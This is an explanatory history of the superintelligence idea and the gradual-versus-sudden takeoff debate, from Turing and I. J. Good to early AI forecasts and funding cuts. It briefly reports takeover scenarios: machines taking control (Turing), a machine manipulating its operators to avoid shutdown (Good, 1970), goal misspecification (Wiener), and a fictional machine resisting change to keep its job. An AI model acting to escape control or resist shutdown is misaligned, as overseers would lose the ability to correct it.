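# The origins of the idea of superintelligence and the debate over gradual or sudden takeoff

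## What superintelligence and gradual takeoff mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field of thought. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and other mathematicians who worked with the first electronic computers discussed whether machines might become superintelligent, and people who take the prospect seriously have argued ever since about how it would happen. The passage of machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it is commonly called takeoff. Some expect a sudden takeoff, within days or weeks, perhaps inside a single laboratory. Others expect a gradual takeoff lasting years, with many companies and countries advancing together and plenty of signs along the way.

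Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden affects how much warning people get and how much time they have to correct mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if each new AI system is a great leap beyond the last, society loses its chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which covers social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. The intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. The definition excludes a program that only plays superb chess, as well as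 companies and the scientific community. These groups can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher threshold, describing a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine could be better than every physicist at physics and every lawyer at law, and still achieve less than a laboratory with thousands of staff. So two people could agree about every event of the coming decades and still disagree about how long takeoff lasted, because they chose different endpoints.

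The starting point is no easier to define. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person; many authors use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. But machine abilities improve unevenly, so a system can exceed human level at some tasks and fall short of it at others. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent feats a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to continuing limits on long, complex tasks.

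Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" "very slippery" terms in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She says that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it, so they expect a longer wait between AGI and superintelligence. Bostrom has also become less exact. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he declines to define either term precisely, and he allows in a footnote that there may be no particular moment when anyone launches a superintelligence, only a series of small advances spread over time.

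### The feedback loop

People who expect machines to quickly surpass the human level, instead of settling near it, usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines.

A program rewriting its own code is only one form of recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a loop that can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human scientists, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. Ord uses the term very broadly, for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon taper off. By that definition,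 recursive self-improvement is already happening, because AI helps write the code of new AI systems.

Recursive improvement can be too weak to notice. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, so the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products organised almost everything its employees did, a 10 percent improvement in all of them might raise the company's output by nearly 10 percent, and the feedback would begin to matter.

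An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement, but recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the difference with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It measures roughly how much further improvement each improvement causes. When the number is below 1, the chain of improvements dies out, though it can still add a good deal first. If every gain led to another half its size, for example, the chain would add up to twice the first gain. In the paper's simulations, feedback below 1 still makes AI reach capability thresholds sooner, and a period slightly above 1 need not look like a takeoff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself show that self-improvement is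 self-sustaining.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

"Gradual takeoff" may mean that takeoff will last a long time, that progress will stay on its earlier trend, or that the whole world will advance together. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

Speed is how much calendar time the transition to superintelligence takes. Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, gives the scale from Bostrom's book, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed also depends on what is being measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which abilities improve quickly inside laboratories but the economy adopts them slowly. Outsiders would then see little of the progress until companies decided to release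 their systems.

A takeoff is continuous if progress follows its past trend. Barnett quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above what one would expect from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. For example, if a test score has doubled every year for a decade and a new system multiplies it by 32 overnight, that is five doublings at once, or a discontinuity of five years.

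Smooth progress can still be fast. A quantity that doubles every month rises by only about 2.3 percent a day, but it grows 4,096-fold in a year. If it was already doubling every month the year before, someone extrapolating the trend would have predicted that rise. AI development is a milder example. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can accomplish. Together these multiply to about elevenfold growth a year, which the paper rounds down to tenfold. Ten more years at the tenfold rate would mean a ten-billion-fold increase.

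Trends whose growth rate changes are harder to classify. Suppose the score that doubled every year starts doubling every month. After twelve months it reaches the level the old trend would have reached in twelve years, so it is eleven years ahead. This looks like an enormous discontinuity if the score is checked once a year, but not if it is checked daily. Barnett records a similar complaint about the word "continuous". Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the 1700s without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution would have been badly wrong.

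Concentration is about whether one system or project advances far ahead of the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pictured a single system that quickly advances beyond the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this, but still argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares several such views, which fall into more than two camps. Yudkowsky's scenario has both a jump and a single winner. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects an intelligence explosion with neither. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expects no jump but thinks one project could get massively ahead.

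Simple arithmetic helps explain Kokotajlo's combination. While abilities double once a year, a laboratory with a three-month lead over its nearest rival has systems about 19 percent more capable. Once abilities double every month, the same lead makes its systems eight times as capable, even if nobody has made a breakthrough and the rival is working as fast as before. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all race more likely. The three questions are separate, but the answer to the first affects the likely answer to the third.

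### Three shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time never changes. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. The quantities in the table all start at 100 and initially grow at a rate of 10 a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
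|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |

After two years, the linear, exponential and hyperbolic quantities are so close that ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference, but then they diverge. The linear quantity takes ten years to double and another twenty to double again. The exponential one doubles about every seven years for as long as the growth lasts. The hyperbolic one first doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter. These shrinking intervals add up to ten years, at which point the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Futurists borrowed the word for the "technological singularity", a predicted period of technological change too fast for people to foresee what follows.

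Nothing real becomes infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI will. Growth would reach a limit before the critical date, and the curve would flatten into an S. This objection to hyperbolic models is weaker than it first appears, because a formula that followed the last column until five weeks before the critical date would already have predicted a hundredfold rise, most of it in the final year.

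The shape of AI's growth depends partly on what one plots. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each step in ability takes a constant multiple of the computing power ("compute") needed for the previous step, exponentially growing compute produces only linear gains in ability. If ability instead rises in proportion to compute, it also grows exponentially. They name recursive self-improvement as the factor that could push growth beyond exponential, though they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

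### Why "slow takeoff" confuses people

Christiano popularized the phrase "slow takeoff", by which he meant a smooth takeoff, and he proposed a test for it based on how early the growth of the world economy speeds up. Hardly anyone in the debate uses the phrase to mean a takeoff that lasts decades, though newcomers take it that way.

Cotra shows how far apart the ordinary and technical senses are. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other technologies. The fast and slow views differ on how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, then takes perhaps weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On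 the slow view, the feedback has to pass through the physical industries that AI depends on, so it builds up less abruptly, but in Cotra's account the world still becomes unrecognisable "within a matter of years". Cotra suspects that most sceptics believe neither view and think AI will only speed research up modestly or keep it from slowing down. That would mean they expect no takeoff at all, which puts the "slow" camp much closer to the "fast" camp than to the sceptics.

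A slow takeoff could even reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complained in 2024 that this makes the term misleading, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. If progress is smooth, each generation of AI helps to develop the next from early on, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Scott Alexander makes the same point with graphs in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where the "slow" curve is higher everywhere when the two are overlaid. That depends on how the curves are drawn, since a lucky insight that came early enough would put the sudden curve ahead.

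Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or else "soft" and "hard". The second pair is also ambiguous, because the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* separates hard from soft takeoff by speed alone, while Barnett's catalogue associates hard takeoff with a single system that outpaces the rest of the world. The phrase "slow takeoff" was Christiano's, but he no longer expects progress to be slow. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and called for a pause in development.

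## The first arguments that machines would surpass people, 1950–1965

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin among the Machines* that people were creating their own successors. The essay applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. People kept giving machines more power and more ways of regulating themselves, and Butler thought self-regulation would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI. In the essay, people make all the improvements to machines, and the change takes ages. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and his novel *Erewhon* (1872) described a country that had largely done this. Turing read *Erewhon* in his teens and cited it when he wrote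 about machines surpassing people.

### Alan Turing's two talks of 1951

By 1951 Turing was working at Manchester with one of the first electronic computers. In a talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he disputed the common belief that nobody can make a machine think. He proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it.

Turing proposed that a schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings would teach it by typewriter, mostly through games such as chess and Go. The machine would keep a chronological list of every remark and move, with indexes showing when a given word or board pattern had come up before. When it had to choose, it would look up similar situations, check what it had done and how that had turned out, and at first follow the majority of the precedents. The schoolmaster would mark outcomes as good or bad with two keys, one for pleasure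 and one for pain. The machine would come to treat other things as good or bad because they had often accompanied one of the keys. A tape of random digits would also influence its choices, so that experience did not completely determine its behaviour.

The machine would also get better at learning. Its memory would eventually include its own earlier states, so it could look up what it had been thinking. At a late stage it would investigate its own rule for weighing conflicting precedents and perhaps find a more sophisticated one. This is modest self-improvement, but Turing did not base his forecast on it.

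Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". His reasons were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These are reasons to expect machines to pull ahead eventually, but they don't imply any particular speed. An immortal machine that learned no faster than a schoolchild would need decades to overtake a good scientist. Turing also said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, and he suggested no way to prevent this. He thought intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

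Turing was more cautious about dates in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC broadcast of May 1951. He thought that by the end of the century people could probably program a machine to answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a man. (Programs that could do this in a sustained conversation arrived in the 2020s.) He thought the machine would probably need at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester computer, unless storage techniques improved, and nobody yet knew what program to put in it. He called the danger of machines more intelligent than people "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought they would feel greatly humbled.

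Turing's thousand years is consistent with his "not long". The thousand years is an outer limit on the date, counted from 1951, while "not long" refers to the wait after machines begin to think. He could therefore expect takeoff to start late and then go quickly.

Scholars disagree about how much of this Turing meant. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". Bernardo Gonçalves reads them as serious satire of intellectuals who protected their standing by insisting that no machine could rival them. He thinks Turing believed such machines were possible and hoped they would distribute power more widely by making intellectual work ordinary. Gonçalves points out that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, to audiences that included mathematicians, newspaper readers and radio listeners. This is good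 evidence that Turing took the possibility of superior machines seriously, but weaker evidence that he took the loss of control seriously, since he gave it only one sentence and a reference to a satirical novel.

### Critical size and von Neumann's "singularity"

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing compared minds to nuclear reactors. When a neutron enters a reactor below critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away, but above that size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are below critical size for ideas, because an idea presented to them prompts, on average, less than one in reply. He asked whether a machine could be above it. His biographer Andrew Hodges, in *The Turing Test, 1950*, takes this to mean that machine intelligence could take off once it reached a critical mass. Recent models of self-improvement that use a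 reproduction number have the same threshold.

The mathematician John von Neumann, another designer of early computers, had talked of a critical size in 1949 lectures on how one automaton could build another. He argued that automata below a certain complexity can only build others simpler than themselves. Above it, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton building others more complex and more capable than itself. lukeprog judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann described a chain of ever better machines, but he was discussing complexity and reproduction, and the quoted passages contain no reason why a more complex automaton should build the next one faster.

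Von Neumann's better-known contribution is the word "singularity", which his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recorded in the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and human life were changing ever faster. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

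Ulam's recollection is weak evidence for any theory of superintelligence. It is one sentence about an undated conversation, it does not mention thinking machines, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Ulam told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter of 30 December 1957 that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who later made the word famous, remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress. Von Neumann's own article, *Can We Survive Technology?*, supports this reading, because the crisis it describes comes from accelerating industry running out of geographical and political room.

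If either man meant "essential singularity" in its strict mathematical sense, the term suits an unpredictable future better than one of infinitely fast change. Near an essential singularity, a function behaves so erratically that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. A hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite point, has a simpler kind of singularity called a pole.

### Norbert Wiener on the wrong purpose

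Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought machines could become dangerous long before they were cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described checkers programs that learned from their past games and could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of training. The programmers could in principle work out why a program played as it did, but perhaps not until long after the game.

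This delay matters most when the machine has the wrong goal. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. His more frightening example is a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch an attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener warns that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

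Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both perfectly intelligent and perfectly obedient, any more than a Roman slave could. He expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time, though that level might keep rising. He did not predict a sudden takeoff.

### I. J. Good's forecasts

The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, offered a reason for machines to improve faster and faster, which Turing had not done. He traced the idea to a book review he had published in 1951, but first described it at any length in a lecture at IBM, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Perceptrons were Frank Rosenblatt's simple networks of artificial neurons. Once people had built a good enough machine, which might cost $100 million, they could set it to design a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good predicted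 that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to human extinction would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also gave a reason to expect a sudden takeoff. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size, so the world would go from having no very good machines to having many superb ones in "a very short transition period". He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This was an early proposal for making takeoff more gradual, but its premise turned out to be wrong. People were using chess programs, translation software and chatbots long before any machine could design its successor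 unaided. Good seems to have moved away from the premise by 1965, when he expected close partnerships of people and machines to produce the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine existed.

His dates were also wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he guessed 1978 for the whole development, including the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

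### The ultraintelligent machine of 1965

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is slightly stricter than the usual definition of superintelligence, which allows a few exceptions. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. He cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might also make the human race redundant.

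Most of the paper is about the brain, because Good expected engineers to borrow from it. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a large group of neurons, a "cell assembly", that fires together. In Good's version, an assembly dominates the cortex for about half a second, then tires and breaks up. Smaller, more densely connected groups within it, the subassemblies, stay active for between a second and several minutes and help determine which assembly fires next. This would explain how someone can recite hundreds of digits of pi. The digit 5 is followed by different digits at different points in pi, so the last digit alone is not enough of a cue, but the fading traces of the last six digits are.

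Good used this theory to design a machine. It would contain a very large artificial neural net, with millions of units working in parallel and perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, and an ordinary computer for routine calculation. Positive and negative reinforcement would adjust the net's connections, much as in teaching a child. The machine would need to be very good at language, but its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning first, because the net could learn meanings. Later AI systems did not adopt the radio links or subassemblies, but the rest of the design broadly describes today's leading systems, which are huge neural nets that run on many processors in parallel and learn language without being given a theory of meaning.

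Good also thought that money could substitute for ingenuity. He suggested that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, but so might a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is a little circular, because people could only trust the machine's advice on controlling it if it was already fairly docile. By 1970 Good was more worried. In remarks that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and later replace them with robots. He thought people would have to keep an eye on its motivation, as they should with politicians.

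### Good's argument step by step

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. The machine and its successors will use this ability.
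5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's main argument that people could build an ultraintelligent machine was about cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. In a longer version of the argument, published in 1962, he said the hard part was to build a machine that matched a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times more than matching the lizard, but matching a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than matching an ordinary baby.

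The range of human ability suggests that small physical differences can have large intellectual effects, but it does not show how far intelligence could exceed Newton's. Good argued that human brains may have stopped growing for reasons that would not limit a machine, such as the weight of the head. He admitted that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, but he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling near the human level. A weaker premise would be enough for the argument, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the process.

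Designing a machine is an intellectual activity, but somebody also has to manufacture and test the result. Good expected the designers of the first machine to proceed by speculation, theory and experiment, and he warned that experiments on his brain theory would be laborious and expensive. A cleverer designer would waste fewer experiments but would still have to wait for the results of the rest.

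**An ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.** People would design the first one, and it would be a better designer than they are, so it ought to improve on their work. However, Good's definition compares the machine only with individual people. A $100 million computer is the work of a large organisation, which could still outperform the ultraintelligent machine. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, if there were enough hardware.

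Good's argument assumes that the machine and its successors will use their ability to design better machines. He knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. His reply addresses a machine that wants to keep its job, but not owners or governments who decide to stop.

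Even if all of this is true, an explosion does not follow, because each machine can improve on the last while the total improvement stays limited. Suppose the second machine is 100 percent better than the first, the third is 50 percent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a superior successor, just as Good says, but none is more than about 4.8 times as good as the first.

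Good's argument also needs a premise he did not state, that each new machine will find the next improvement about as easy as its predecessor found the last one, or easier. The new machine is a better designer, but its problem may be harder because its predecessors have already used the easiest ideas. If each round doubles the machine's ability as a designer, but the next doubling takes three times as much work, the next round will last one and a half times as long. If the work less than doubles each time, the rounds will get shorter.

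An editor had raised something close to this objection in a note at the end of Good's 1962 paper. The editor argued that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection applies equally to designing better machines. Good gave no evidence for the missing premise, which later mathematicians and philosophers stated explicitly.

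The table shows how much depends on it. Each entry is the time needed for ten rounds that each double the machine's ability, a roughly thousandfold gain in total.

| First round | Each round half as long as the last | All rounds equal | Each round 10% longer | Each round twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 16 months | 85 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |
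| 10 years | 20 years | 100 years | 159 years | 10,230 years |

The missing premise rules out the last column but does not favour any of the rows. Someone could accept every step of Good's argument, add the premise, and still expect the thousandfold gain to take either two months or a century. In 1962 Good wrote that medicine and other pressing fields would make "giant strides every month", and he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed. But he did not derive these rates from the argument, which contains no estimate of how long a round takes. His own plans might have made the rounds rather long, since he expected people to educate the first machine much like a child before asking it to design the second.

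## Promises, funding collapses and steady gains in AI research, 1956–2011

While Good was guessing at dates for an intelligence explosion, other researchers were trying to write the first intelligent programs. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, four of them asked for funding to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. They suspected that the computers of 1955 were too slow and had too little memory to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was "our inability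 to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) listed self-improvement as one of seven research topics but gave no estimate of how fast a self-improving machine would get better. John McCarthy, the first of its four authors, recalled in 2006 that the 1956 workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) cites the remark in a review of past AI forecasts, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

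### The Logic Theorist and the ten-year predictions

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a working program. The Logic Theorist, written with the programmer Clifford Shaw, proved theorems in symbolic logic. It worked backward from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would imply it. If it found only a partial match, it tried to prove the missing step next. There were far too many possible proofs to check, so the program used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose what to try. Newell had been fascinated by heuristics since his student days, when he took every class that the mathematician George Polya taught (Laird and Rosenbloom, *The Research of Allen Newell*, 1992). The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of one was neater than the book's.

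On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The talk, printed as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 1996, when the program EQP proved a conjecture from the 1930s; beyond dispute by 2026 |
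| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; by the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for the real thing |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Has not happened |

Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date. His evidence was thin. The examples in his talk included a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, and a third that played checkers fairly well. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs. Conversable Economist reprints much of the talk in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

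Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. A reply in the same journal, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for anyone who wanted honour as a prophet in their own time, which was never to make negative predictions. In 1998 Simon told the computer scientist William Rapaport, in an email exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, that he considered the predictions a highly successful exercise and would make them again for the same reasons. He may have meant that the direction was right, which it was for chess and theorems, although the timing was wrong by a factor of about four.

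### How optimistic the researchers of the 1960s were

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But a machine can lack a comparative advantage in a job and still be better at it, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does well to leave the typing to him. Simon could therefore expect people to stay employed and still mean that machines would be able to do every job. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes a more extreme passage that Simon wrote the same year. Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to take over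 every human function in organisations, and he expected the workforce to contain fewer scientists and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers".

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was more definite, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He died in 2016, before machines had surpassed people in general intelligence.

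The best-known forecast of a sudden takeoff from this period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The journalist also called Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when it could barely move down a straight corridor.

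Some well-placed people were never convinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Minsky thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast.) Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, told the same panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, whose individual components had no simple functions of their own. Today's neural networks fit that description rather well, though they run on conventional digital chips.

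Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, provided the only good evidence of what the rest of the field believed. In a survey published in 1973, he asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later. No such system existed by 2022, so the roughly 59 percent who expected one within 50 years were too optimistic. Even so, the typical answer in the survey was decades later than Simon's or Minsky's.

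### Why the early methods did not scale

When a program plans by looking ahead, the possible futures it has to consider multiply with each step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives 1,225 lines of play, and three moves by each side give about 1.8 billion. A computer that examined 10,000 positions a second would need about two days to search these, and looking one more move ahead would take more than two months. Researchers called this problem combinatorial explosion.

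A program can skip many of these lines. Once it has found one reply that ruins a candidate move, it need not examine the others. If it always examines the best moves first, it has to search only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion lines. Each further half-move then multiplies the work by roughly 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. This fits the experience of chess programmers. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a computer must be six times as fast to search one level deeper. The work still grows exponentially, so a method that succeeds on a small problem can be useless on a slightly larger one.

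Unlike chess, which has fixed rules and a small board, ordinary conversation requires a vast amount of background knowledge, and nobody had a way to supply a program with it. Minsky's students at MIT therefore worked on artificial "microworlds" that left out nearly all of the real world's detail. The most admired microworld program was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971), which answered typed questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It could work out what "it" referred to and explain why it had moved a block. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration, and that the program was never robust even within its tiny world.

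Neural networks ran into a different obstacle. The simplest version of Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, the output must be 1, so *a* is greater than *t*.
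- With only the second input on, *b* is greater than *t* for the same reason.
- With both on, the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

But if *a* and *b* each exceed *t*, their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The conditions contradict each other, so no amount of training will find weights that work.

A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit can compute "at least one input is on", another "both are on", and a third can fire when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this, but they had no good method of training the hidden layer. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits of this sort for simple networks, and funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes a leading 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich, who dismissed learning in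 random networks in two sentences because no attempt had succeeded. The approach she dismissed later produced the best AI systems of the 2020s, which are many-layered neural networks.

### ALPAC, Lighthill and the cuts

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. Machine translation was the first field to go through one. American defence and intelligence agencies had paid for machine translation research to help them read Russian science. In 1964 the sponsors set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the results. Pierce, the sceptic on the 1961 panel, chaired it.

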